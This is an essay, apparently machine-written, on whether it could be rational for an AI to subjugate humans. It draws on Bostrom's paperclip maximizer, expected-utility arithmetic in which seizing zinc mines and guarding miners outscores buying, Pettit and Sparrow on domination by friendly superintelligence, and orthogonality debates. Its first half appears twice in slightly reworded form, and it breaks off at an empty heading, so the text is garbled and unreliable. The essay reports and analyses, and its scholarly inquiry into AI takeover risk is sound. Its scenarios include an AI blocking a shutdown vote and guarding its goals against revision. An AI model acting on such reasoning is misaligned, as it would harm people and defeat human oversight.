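# Could it be rational for an AI to subjugate humans, and must anyone who takes its side be a misanthrope?

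## What would it mean for an AI to subjugate humans, and to do so rationally?

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least the 1960s about what might happen if people built machines more intelligent than themselves. Some fear that such machines would wipe humanity out, while others have described a future in which humans survive under the machines' rule. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI) research, as saying that people might never regain control once computers had it, and that with luck the computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from that remark and argues that even a well-kept pet is a slave.

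Could ruling over humans make sense for an AI, given its goals? And must a person who takes the AI's side be a misanthrope, meaning someone who hates humankind or, as recent philosophers use the word, judges humankind as a whole negatively on moral grounds? The answers depend largely on what "rational" and "subjugate" mean, and philosophers use both words in more than one way.

### A machine that makes paperclips

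An agent is anything that acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals. Its beliefs are its picture of how things are and what would result from the actions available to it. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal.

In a stock example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), an AI's sole final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Suppose the paperclips are made of steel wire, which needs a zinc coating to prevent rust, and humans own the zinc. The AI then has the instrumental goal of getting zinc from humans. If somebody invented a cheap rustproof steel, the AI would lose that goal but keep its final goal of making paperclips.

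Here, saying that the machine "wants" paperclips means that it selects whatever actions it estimates will lead to more of them. It need not feel anything about paperclips or people. Bostrom warns against reading human drives into artificial minds, and allows that a very capable system might contain nothing that clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to whatever ends an agent has. Two standard ways to make this idea precise are to compare the value of the agent's options and to check whether its intentions are coherent.

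### Comparing options by expected utility

An agent rarely knows for certain what its actions will lead to. Expected utility theory tells it how to choose anyway. The utility of an outcome measures how strongly the agent prefers it, and the expected utility of an act, as Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines it, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

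EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that act A leads to outcome 1, u₁ is the utility of that outcome, and so on. The rational choice is the act with the highest total.

Suppose the paperclip machine's utility is the number of paperclips, and it has two options (the figures are invented). It can buy zinc, which gives it a 95% chance of making 1,000,000 paperclips and a 5% chance of making 200,000 if the miners strike. Or it can seize the mines and hold the miners under permanent guard, which has a 30% chance of success and would yield 4,000,000 paperclips. If the attempt fails, the humans dismantle the machine and it makes none.

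Buy: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 200,000 = 960,000

Subjugate: 0.30 × 4,000,000 + 0.70 × 0 = 1,200,000

On these numbers, the machine does better on average by subjugating the miners. But this result is fragile, because buying does better if the chance of successful subjugation falls below 24%. The result depends just as much on the machine's goal. If the machine had the same beliefs but cared only about making at least 900,000 paperclips, with no credit for extra ones, it would buy, because buying reaches that goal with probability 0.95 and subjugation with probability 0.30.

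Expected utility theory does not rule out the violent option as such. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose work the Alignment Forum's *Expected utility* summarizes, based the theory on four axioms about preference. One axiom, for example, requires an agent who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. The axioms constrain how preferences relate to one another, but not what they are about, so the miners' suffering counts in the machine's decision only if the machine already cares about it or expects it to affect paperclip output.

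### Intending the means, or giving up the end

The means-end requirement, which uses no numbers, is that an agent who intends an end and believes some means to be necessary for it must intend the means or give up the end. Broome (2005) states it more exactly in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*. Rationality requires of an agent that, if it intends e, believes that e will come about only if m does, and believes that m will come about only if it intends m, then it intends m. The last condition allows for means that will come about as side effects. In Broome's example, the Queen must be awake at six to catch a plane, but she is getting up at five anyway to feed the corgis, so she can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six.

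Why does it matter that the agent may give up the end instead? Consider two ways of placing the word "requires":

- *Narrow scope:* if the agent intends the end and believes the means necessary, then rationality requires it to intend the means.
- *Wide scope:* rationality requires the agent to make the whole conditional true (if it intends the end and believes the means necessary, it intends the means).

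Suppose the machine intends to make a billion paperclips this year and believes it will succeed only if it intends to subjugate the miners. On the narrow reading, rationality requires it to intend their subjugation. If agents ought to do what rationality requires, then the machine *ought* to intend this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a human version, in which a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he must intend to kill his rival to do so. Philosophers call the problem "bootstrapping", since the agent seems to have created a reason for a terrible act merely by adopting a goal. Broome finds it incredible that adopting a goal could create such a reason. The goal may be pointless, stupid or harmful, and adopting it does not improve it.

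On the wide reading, which Broome favours, it does not follow that rationality requires the machine to intend the subjugation. The machine can also satisfy the requirement by dropping its plan for a billion paperclips or by revising its belief that nothing else will work. The requirement rules out only keeping both the plan and the belief while refusing the means. Broome compares the mistaken inference to a fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but this does not make a bachelor like Tom *necessarily* unmarried, since he could have married last year.

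Joseph Raz thinks that a reason to do one thing or another is also a reason to do each of them. Broome argues against this with an example. You have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do that by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. You have a reason to eat the lunch, but it does not follow that you have any reason to kill yourself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* records the complaint that the wide reading treats all the ways out of incoherence alike, even though giving up a well-supported belief because one dislikes where it leads seems a poor way to become rational. But one can also stop the bootstrapping without settling the scope of the requirement, by denying that the demands of rationality always supply reasons. Broome was undecided about this in 2005, and in *Is rationality normative?*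 (2007) he reports that he can find no satisfactory argument that they do. So a defender of the narrow reading can also admit that the machine's plan is coherent without granting that the machine ought to carry it out.

In practice, the requirement would probably not demand much of the paperclip machine, because it covers only means that the agent believes to be *necessary*. Someone who intends to go to Alaska can coherently refuse to fly, so long as she thinks she can go by sea. Likewise, the machine can get zinc from a seller or a scrapyard. Expected utility sets a lower bar for subjugation, which only has to score better than the alternatives.

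However, the freedom to give up its goal may be worth little to this machine. People usually abandon a goal because pursuing it would harm something else they care about. A machine with a single final goal has no such reason. It can drop its plan to make a billion paperclips this year, but it would do so only for a plan it expected to produce more paperclips.

### What counts as subjugation

The most developed account of being under another's power comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party), and above all from Philip Pettit. Republicans hold that a person can lack freedom even if nobody is interfering with her. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The slave still lacks freedom because he acts only with his master's permission. Under Pettit's 1997 definition, which Sparrow adopts, one agent dominates another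 to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

*What is arbitrary power?* (2017) distinguishes three views of what makes power arbitrary. It may be that nothing constrains the power, that the people subject to it do not control it, or that nothing forces it to track their interests. Pettit first held the third view and later adopted the second. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, illustrates Pettit's later view with an example. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and asks her to return it only on a day's notice. The friend interferes with his choice when she makes him wait, but she does not dominate him, because she is acting on his terms. She would dominate him if she kept the key because she had decided on her own that it was good for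 him.

Subjugation here means placing living humans under lasting control that they can neither contest nor leave. It is one of the more severe forms of domination, whereas a bullied employee who could find another job suffers a mild one.

Subjugation differs from extermination, and the two may be rational in different circumstances. An agent that kills the miners can no longer command them, but it also doesn't need to guard them. In Bostrom's best-known version of the paperclip story, the machine uses human bodies as raw material, which is extermination and worse than subjugation.

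It is harder to say whether economic defeat counts as domination. Suppose the machine earns so much from its paperclips that it outbids everyone for zinc, and then for steel and land. People grow poorer and their wishes count for less, though nobody has to obey the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports a disagreement that bears on this case. Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that being dominated means having a master, an agent on whose will one depends. Writers influenced by Marx and by the nineteenth-century labour movement reply that a worker who must accept some boss is unfree even before she meets one. The entry also mentions warehouses where an algorithm decides workers' workloads and dismissals, usually with no way for them to contest the result.

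The narrower view fits the question of rational subjugation better, because markets do not make choices and so cannot make them rationally or irrationally. But the boundary is not sharp. If competition went so far that people could not eat without an AI's permission, the AI would have a master's power over them without having used force.

### The friendly master

Sparrow's essay is about "friendly" superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds human ability in virtually every field and cares about human welfare. Many researchers think building such a machine is the solution to the dangers of AI. Sparrow thinks it would not solve the central problem, because the machine could still interfere in whatever people did, restrained only by its own good will.

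Sparrow considers the reply that the machine might interfere only in people's interests. He answers that it would still be a dictator, and that power used for people's good is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. Another reply is that the machine might ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, as a good civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but a free people needs a government that it can stop, if necessary by overthrowing it, as well as one that listens. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a machine could defeat any attempt to stop it.

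Sparrow holds that people would be unfree even if engineers could guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. He concedes that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. In his view, people would be safe from domination only if its design made the machine incapable of wanting to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine limited in this way would count as an agent.

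This argument may prove too much. Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could restrain the slave together, though none could do it alone. If good will offers no protection against domination, the slave is unfree. But anyone's neighbours could join forces against her in the same way, so by Pettit's standard nobody has ever been free. Simpson concludes that this standard is impossible to meet, and that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue.

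Lovett's proposed repair is to distinguish people who merely could combine from those who are already poised to do so. A class of students could throw their professor out of the room, but no student expects the others to join in, so the professor can ignore the possibility. I think this repair helps Sparrow, because a superintelligence would not need others to join it.

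## What would it mean for an AI to subjugate humans, and to do so rationally?

Philosophers and computer scientists have debated since at least the 1960s what might happen if people built machines more intelligent than themselves. Some fear that such machines would wipe humanity out, while others have described humans living on under the machines' rule. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI) research, as saying that people might never regain control once computers had it, and that with luck the computers might keep them as pets. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from that remark and argues that even a well-kept pet is a slave.

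Could it make sense for an AI to rule over humans, given its goals? And must a person who takes the AI's side be a misanthrope? A misanthrope is someone who hates humankind or, as recent philosophers use the word, morally condemns humankind as a whole. The answers depend largely on what "rational" and "subjugate" mean, and philosophers use both words in more than one way.

### A machine that makes paperclips

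An agent is anything that acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals. Its beliefs are its view of how things are and what its available actions would lead to. An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help it achieve the final ones.

In a stock example from *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose sole final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Suppose that it makes them from steel wire, which needs a zinc coating to stop it rusting, and that humans own the zinc. The AI then has the instrumental goal of getting zinc from humans. If somebody invented a cheap rustproof steel, that goal would disappear, but the final goal of making paperclips would not change.

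Saying that the machine "wants" paperclips means only that it selects whatever actions it estimates will lead to more of them. It need not feel anything about paperclips or people. Bostrom warns against reading human drives into artificial minds and allows that a very capable system might contain nothing that clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, which is skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever those ends are. The two standard ways to make this idea precise are to compare the value of an agent's options and to check whether its intentions are coherent.

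### Comparing options by expected utility

An agent rarely knows for certain what its actions will lead to. Expected utility theory tells it how to choose anyway. The utility of an outcome measures how strongly the agent prefers it, and the expected utility of an act, as Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines it, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

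EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that act A leads to outcome 1, u₁ is the utility of that outcome, and so on. The rational choice is the act with the highest total.

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the paperclip machine's utility is the number of paperclips and that it has two options. It can buy zinc, which gives it a 95% chance of making 1,000,000 paperclips and a 5% chance of making only 200,000 because the miners strike. Or it can seize the mines and hold the miners under permanent guard, which has a 30% chance of succeeding and yielding 4,000,000 paperclips. If that fails, the humans dismantle the machine and it makes none.

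Buy: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 200,000 = 960,000

Subjugate: 0.30 × 4,000,000 + 0.70 × 0 = 1,200,000

On these numbers, the machine does better on average by subjugating the miners, but if the chance of success falls below 24%, buying is better. The result also depends on the machine's goal. A machine with the same beliefs would buy if it cared only about whether it made at least 900,000 paperclips, because buying reaches that goal with probability 0.95 and subjugation with probability 0.30.

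Expected utility theory does not rule out the violent option as such. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose work the Alignment Forum's *Expected utility* summarizes, based the theory on four axioms about preference. One of them implies that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The axioms govern how preferences fit together but place no limit on what they are about, so the miners' suffering affects the machine's expected utility only if the machine already cares about it or expects it to affect paperclip output.

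### Intending the means, or giving up the end

The means-end requirement, which uses no numbers, is that an agent who intends an end and believes some means to be necessary for it must intend the means or give up the end. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, states it more exactly: rationality requires of an agent that, if it intends e, believes that e will come about only if m does, and believes that m will come about only if it intends m, then it intends m. Broome includes the second belief to deal with side effects. For example, the Queen must be awake at six to catch a plane, but she is getting up at five anyway to feed the corgis, so she can be perfectly rational without intending to be awake at six.

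Why does it matter that the agent may give up the end instead? Consider two ways of placing the word "requires":

- *Narrow scope:* if the agent intends the end and believes the means necessary, then rationality requires it to intend the means.
- *Wide scope:* rationality requires the agent to make the whole conditional true (if it intends the end and believes the means necessary, it intends the means).

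Suppose the machine intends to make a billion paperclips this year and believes it will manage this only if it intends to subjugate the miners. On the narrow reading, rationality requires it to intend to subjugate them. If agents ought to do what rationality requires, then the machine *ought* to intend this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a human version, in which someone intends to stay in power and believes that he must intend to kill his rival to do so. Philosophers call the problem "bootstrapping", because the agent seems to have created a reason for a terrible act merely by adopting a goal. Broome finds that incredible. A goal may be pointless, stupid or harmful, and adopting it doesn't make it any better.

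On the wide reading, which Broome favours, it does not follow that rationality requires the machine to intend the subjugation. The machine can satisfy the requirement by intending it, by dropping the plan for a billion paperclips, or by revising its belief that nothing else will work. Rationality forbids only keeping the plan and the belief while refusing the means. Broome compares the mistaken inference to a known fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried; but even if Tom is a bachelor, he is not *necessarily* unmarried, since he could have married last year.

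Joseph Raz defends the inference. On Broome's reading, Raz thinks that a reason to do one thing or another is also a reason to do each of them. Broome replies that you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, which you could do by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. You have a reason to eat the lunch, but it does not follow that you have any reason to kill yourself.

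The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* records an objection to the wide reading, which is that it treats all ways of resolving incoherence alike. Giving up a well-supported belief because one dislikes where it leads seems a poor way to become rational. But one can also stop the bootstrapping without settling the scope of the requirement, by denying that the demands of rationality always supply reasons. Broome was undecided about this in 2005, and in *Is rationality normative?* (2007) he reports that he can find no satisfactory argument that they do. So a defender of the narrow reading can also admit that the machine's plan is coherent without granting that the machine ought to carry it out.

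The requirement would probably demand little of the paperclip machine in practice, because it covers only means that the agent believes to be *necessary*. Someone who intends to go to Alaska can coherently refuse to fly if she thinks she can go by sea. Likewise, the machine can get zinc from a seller or a scrapyard. Subjugation can more easily count as rational under expected utility, because it only has to score better than the alternatives.

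On the other hand, the freedom to give up the goal may make little difference to this machine. People usually abandon a goal because pursuing it would harm something else they care about, but a machine with a single final goal has nothing else to care about. It can drop the plan to make a billion paperclips this year, but it would do so only for a plan that it expected to produce more paperclips.

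### What counts as subjugation

The most influential recent account of what it is to be under another's power comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, especially the work of Philip Pettit. On this account, a person can lack freedom even if nobody is interfering with her. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because he acts only with the master's permission. Under Pettit's 1997 definition, which Sparrow adopts, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in some of the other's choices.

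*What is arbitrary power?* (2017) distinguishes three accounts of what makes power arbitrary: nothing constrains it, the people subject to it do not control it, or nothing forces it to track their interests. Pettit defined it in terms of interests in his early work and control in his later work. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, explains the later view with an example. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and asks her to return it only on a day's notice. She interferes with his choice when she makes him wait, but she does so on his terms and does not dominate him. She would dominate him if she kept the key because she had decided for herself that it was good for him.

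Domination comes in degrees, and a bullied employee who could find another job suffers a mild form of it. Subjugation is a severe form. It means placing living humans under lasting control that they can neither contest nor escape.

This separates subjugation from extermination. In the version of the paperclip story that Sparrow retells from Bostrom's later book, the machine uses human beings as raw material. That is worse than subjugation, but it may be rational in different circumstances, since an agent that kills the miners can no longer command them and no longer needs to guard them.

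It is harder to say whether economic defeat counts as domination. Suppose the machine earns so much from its paperclips that it outbids everyone for zinc, and then for steel and land. People grow poorer and their wishes count for less, though nobody has to obey the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports a disagreement that bears on this case. Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett hold that domination requires a master, an agent on whose will one depends. Writers in the Marxist and labour-movement traditions reply that a worker who must accept some boss is unfree even before she has met one. The entry also mentions warehouses where an algorithm sets workloads and dismisses people, who typically cannot contest the result.

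The narrower view fits the question of rational subjugation better, because markets do not make choices, rational or otherwise. But the boundary is not sharp. If competition left people unable to eat without an AI's permission, the AI would have a master's power over them even though it had never used force.

### The friendly master

Many people who worry about superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every field, hope to make it "friendly", meaning that it cares about human welfare. Sparrow thinks that the central problem would remain even if such a machine ruled well, because it could still interfere in whatever people did and only its good will would stop it.

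One reply Sparrow considers is that the machine would interfere only in people's interests. He answers that it would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one, because power that serves people's good is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. Another reply is that the machine would ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, as a good civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks a free people needs a government that it can stop, by overthrowing it as a last resort, as well as one that listens. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a machine could defeat any attempt to stop it.

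Sparrow considers a machine that engineers could guarantee would never want to harm anyone, and concedes that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still holds that people would be unfree, since the machine could harm them if it wanted to. They would escape domination only if its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he finds it unclear whether a machine with that limit would count as an agent.

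This argument may prove too much. Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters, none of whom is strong enough to restrain the slave alone, though any two together could. If good will offers no protection against domination, the slave is unfree. But anyone's neighbours could join forces against her in the same way, so by Pettit's standard nobody who lives in society is free. Simpson concludes that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet, and that freedom has to rest partly on other people's virtue.

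One possible repair draws on Lovett, who separates people who merely could combine from people who are already poised to do so. A class of students could throw their professor out of the room, but no student expects the others to join in, so the professor can ignore the possibility. This helps Sparrow's argument, because a superintelligence would need no accomplices. But if we instead follow Simpson and count settled good character as a protection, a reliably friendly machine looks less like a master.

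Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, instead argues that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. This argument concerns how much the loss of freedom matters and does not show that people would remain free. Sparrow himself allows that people might in some circumstances do well to accept the bargain.

An AI can hold power over people without having subjugated them. If humans build a friendly superintelligence and give it power over them, they have made themselves its subjects, and the machine has chosen nothing. We can ask whether it is rational when it acts to gain or keep such power. Suppose people vote to switch the machine off and it stops them for their own good. From then on, they can neither contest its control nor leave it, however kind it is.

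### As a means, or for its own sake

The paperclip machine would subjugate the miners only as a means to get zinc. If it could get the same zinc with the same effort and certainty without controlling people, it would have no reason to prefer control. A machine whose final goal was to rule over humans would still prefer control. It would also have a reason to keep its subjects alive, whereas the paperclip machine has such a reason only while the miners are useful.

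The two cases need different arguments. To defend subjugation as a rational means, one has to show that it serves some other goal better than the alternatives do. The claim that power helps with almost any goal (instrumental convergence) is meant to show this in general. To defend it as a final goal, one has to show that a highly intelligent agent could have such a goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that it could, because it holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

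A machine might also foresee that its mining will leave people helpless and dependent on it, but neither want this nor need it for anything. Similarly, a dentist may know that pulling a tooth will hurt without intending the pain. People left helpless this way would be no better off than if the machine had intended it, but an argument that subjugation is *useful* to the machine would not explain what happened to them.

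### Rational, justified, likely

An agent's rationality depends on its state of mind. Broome (2021), in *Rationality versus normativity*, points out that a person who intends to drink a glass of what she takes to be gin is no less rational if the glass contains petrol. A machine that wrongly believed it had to enslave the miners could therefore be rational in trying to do so. This makes it too easy to conclude that subjugation could be rational. The question is more interesting if we assume that the machine's beliefs are well founded.

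An act can serve an agent's goal without being justified. The Stanford entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits his goal, but on any view that ties reasons to what is really of value, he ought not to have it. Some philosophers would say that he lacks *substantive* rationality, the ability to respond correctly to reasons, including reasons for and against the ends themselves. Broome dislikes this use of the word and would rather say that the madman may be rational but does not do as he ought. David Hume notoriously remarked that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Broome similarly takes Hume to be speaking of reason as a faculty of the mind, not denying that there are reasons against destroying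 the world.

Even if subjugating humans would be rational for some possible agent, it does not follow that any actual AI is likely to attempt it. Bostrom presents orthogonality as a thesis about which minds are possible, and adds that it does not imply that giving a machine whatever goal one likes is easy. The calculation above assumed a 30% chance of success and the single goal of making paperclips. A forecast would have to replace both assumptions with evidence about the systems that people actually build.

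## Can a highly intelligent agent have any goal, even ruling over humans?

A person can want power over others for its own sake. Could a mind much more intelligent than any human want this too, or would it see something wrong with the goal and drop it? Those who think it could keep the goal often start from David Hume's account of the limits of reason.

### What reason can object to

Hume argues in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason and passion do not compete for control of the will, as is commonly thought. Reasoning, he says, either traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects, and neither moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debts, and someone who cares about neither a cause nor its effect will not be moved by learning that they are connected. Hume infers that reason cannot resist a passion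 either, because only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason alone cannot produce one. This is why he calls reason the slave of the passions.

He also argues that passions cannot be false. A belief can be false because it represents things as being a certain way, but a passion, he claims, represents nothing. Being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. A passion is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or leads us to choose means that won't work, and even then the mistake lies in the belief. This explains his remark about the scratched finger, since someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched need not be making either mistake. Hume is not recommending selfishness, because the same is true of someone who chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger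 the slightest unease.

Hume seems to be wrong about anger, since people are usually angry *at* somebody. But his conclusion may not depend on his view of anger. A wish to rule over people is about people, yet it makes no claim about how things are, so no discovery could show it to be false. If a tyrant wants to rule because he believes his subjects will love him for it, evidence that they will hate him may end the wish. But if he wants to rule for its own sake, his wish rests on no belief that evidence could correct.

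### Bostrom's thesis, with and without Hume

Bostrom applies a similar idea to machines. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and he pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where more or less every point represents an agent that could exist. One exception is that a very simple system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal. Another is that an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

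In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, but he defends a restricted version. It excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. A wish to rule over humans is neither kind of goal, and people of ordinary ability have had it.

Hume's view protects the thesis from an obvious objection. Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that subjugating people is wrong, and this belief would make it stop. If Hume is right, the belief alone could not move it. But Hume's theory of motivation is controversial, and Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

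- The belief might motivate the agent, but less strongly than a standing desire to rule.
- High intelligence might not bring the belief with it.
- Someone might be able to build a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, and yet steers effectively towards a given goal.

These are possibilities and not proofs, and the alien system in particular is a conjecture.

Bostrom also has to answer philosophers who think that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will come on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony next Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no strange theory about Tuesdays, and his indifference is simply a fact about him.

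Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because his thesis is about intelligence rather than rationality. The man could be excellent at predicting, planning and choosing means, and could use those skills to schedule all his painful operations for Tuesdays.

Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Suppose there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, as some moral realists believe. A machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts and still be superb at reaching its goals. However, this defence protects the thesis by narrowing what "intelligence" means, so we have to ask whether intelligence in this narrow sense would be enough to overpower humanity.

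### A machine that wants subjects

A machine whose final goal was to rule over humans would usually have a reason to keep them alive. That may not be good for them, because much depends on exactly what the machine counts.

If an AI that wants to rule humans measures its success by how many it rules each year, it has a reason to prevent famines and encourage births, but it would also rather rule ten billion people in misery than one billion in comfort. If it only wants to have *some* subjects, a few hundred would do, and it might get rid of the rest because it sees them as a danger. If its goal is that no human is outside its control, it could achieve this by killing everyone, since no humans would then exist. A programmer's careless wording of the goal could therefore lead an AI to exterminate humans rather than rule them.

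### Possible, buildable, likely

Three claims about such a machine are easy to confuse:

- *Possible:* a highly intelligent agent with this goal could exist.
- *Buildable:* if people can build highly intelligent machines at all, they could build one with this goal.
- *Likely:* the methods that developers use to train AI tend to produce this goal.

Bostrom's thesis is only that highly intelligent agents with any goal are possible. Armstrong argues that they are possible and also that people could build them, though he admits he hasn't proved the second claim.

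He begins with AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which finds the best way to earn whatever reward it is set up to receive. One can turn any measurable goal into a reward, so AIXI could pursue any such goal. No computer could run AIXI, and even the versions that could run in principle need absurd amounts of computing power. Armstrong therefore imagines an agent like AIXI designing a more modest AI that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the design succeeds, the modest AI is possible even though its designer could not be built.

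Someone who denies that an efficient agent could have a certain goal must accept the odd consequence that a human society could not design such an agent, even with huge resources, a strong motive and a million years to work on it. They must also accept that the society could not pursue the goal effectively itself, because Armstrong counts a society acting together as a kind of agent. This is hard to believe about the goal of ruling over people, which empires have pursued with great skill.

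If an AI of roughly human ability had a separate utility function, a programmer could swap that function for another and leave the rest of the program alone. But neural networks do not have a clear, separate part of this kind, so Armstrong turns to the range of human goals. If any human has ever had a goal, he argues, then people who could build a human-level AI could build one with that goal, if necessary by digitally copying that human's brain. His examples range from saints to serial killers, and include the crowds who used to enjoy public executions. Many people in history have also wanted to rule.

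Another of Armstrong's arguments doesn't depend on any tyrant having wanted power purely for its own sake, rather than for safety, wealth or glory. Someone with a gun to her head will do almost anything the gunman demands, and the gun doesn't make her less intelligent. An engineer could put the roles of gunman and victim into one machine. One component would check whether people were under the machine's control, and would punish or erase the rest of the machine if they were not. The rest would work at ruling in order to survive, but the machine as a whole would have ruling as its goal.

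Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for machines more intelligent than humans, because the process that produces them might rule out some goals. One possibility, which he calls *convergence*, is that all such machines would end up with one of a small set of goals. He replies that designers who wanted a particular goal would use every method they knew to preserve it. For convergence to be true, they would have to fail for nearly every goal, even if they anticipated the problem. He allows that this argument is weaker against *incompleteness*, the more modest claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories.

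He then describes an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the results of possible actions. Suppose a human-level machine that wants to rule asks the oracle how many people each of its plans would bring under its control, and then carries out the best plan. Together they form a superintelligent system whose goal is to rule. So anyone who thinks that no superintelligence could have this goal must also think that nobody could build an oracle. That would be surprising, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. However, the argument assumes that the oracle would answer honestly no matter how the questioner meant to use the answer.

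### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for skill at choosing means, but deny that it supports the usual argument that AI threatens humanity. The first premise of that argument is that AI far more intelligent than humans is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. To escape human control, a machine would need more of the *general* intelligence that humans have. The second premise is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve goals that the agent takes as given.

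Chess programs play better than any human but threaten nobody, because they process only the game. To become dangerous, a program would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that could do what the general does could also evaluate whether its goals were worth having, as people sometimes do.

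Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. Writers on AI risk suppose that such a program could work out that dominating the world would help it achieve its goals. Müller and Cannon find no principled reason why it could not also work out that dominating the world would mean suppressing others, perhaps violating their rights.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that the program could consider both thoughts but doubts that this would change what it did. Suppose it considers the claim that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the program will reject the claim as false. If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the program can accept the claim and carry on, because it cares only about winning. It could respond to the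 point about rights in the same way.

Häggström says a highly intelligent agent could revise its goal, but it would need some standard to decide whether another goal was better, and the only standard it has is its present goal. He imagines a paperclip-maker considering whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, so it would usually keep the one it has. A machine that wanted to rule would judge each goal by how many people would end up under its control.

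An agent can sometimes have reason to change its goal. A more powerful AI might order the paperclip-maker to adopt the preservation of ecosystems as its goal, promising 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeyed and threatening to destroy all the paperclips it could find if it refused. The paperclip-maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of this kind. He doubts that there is an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey, but his reasoning would fail if there were. Still, Müller and Cannon's argument is incomplete, because they give good reason to think that a machine general enough to be dangerous could reflect on its goals, but not that it would then give up the wish to rule.

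Their main evidence is that humans sometimes revise their goals after reflection. Häggström suggests we do this partly because we don't know clearly what we want. If he is right, it matters a lot whether a real AI would have one clear goal, like the paperclip-maker, or a muddle of aims, like a person.

### Is intelligence the only real purpose?

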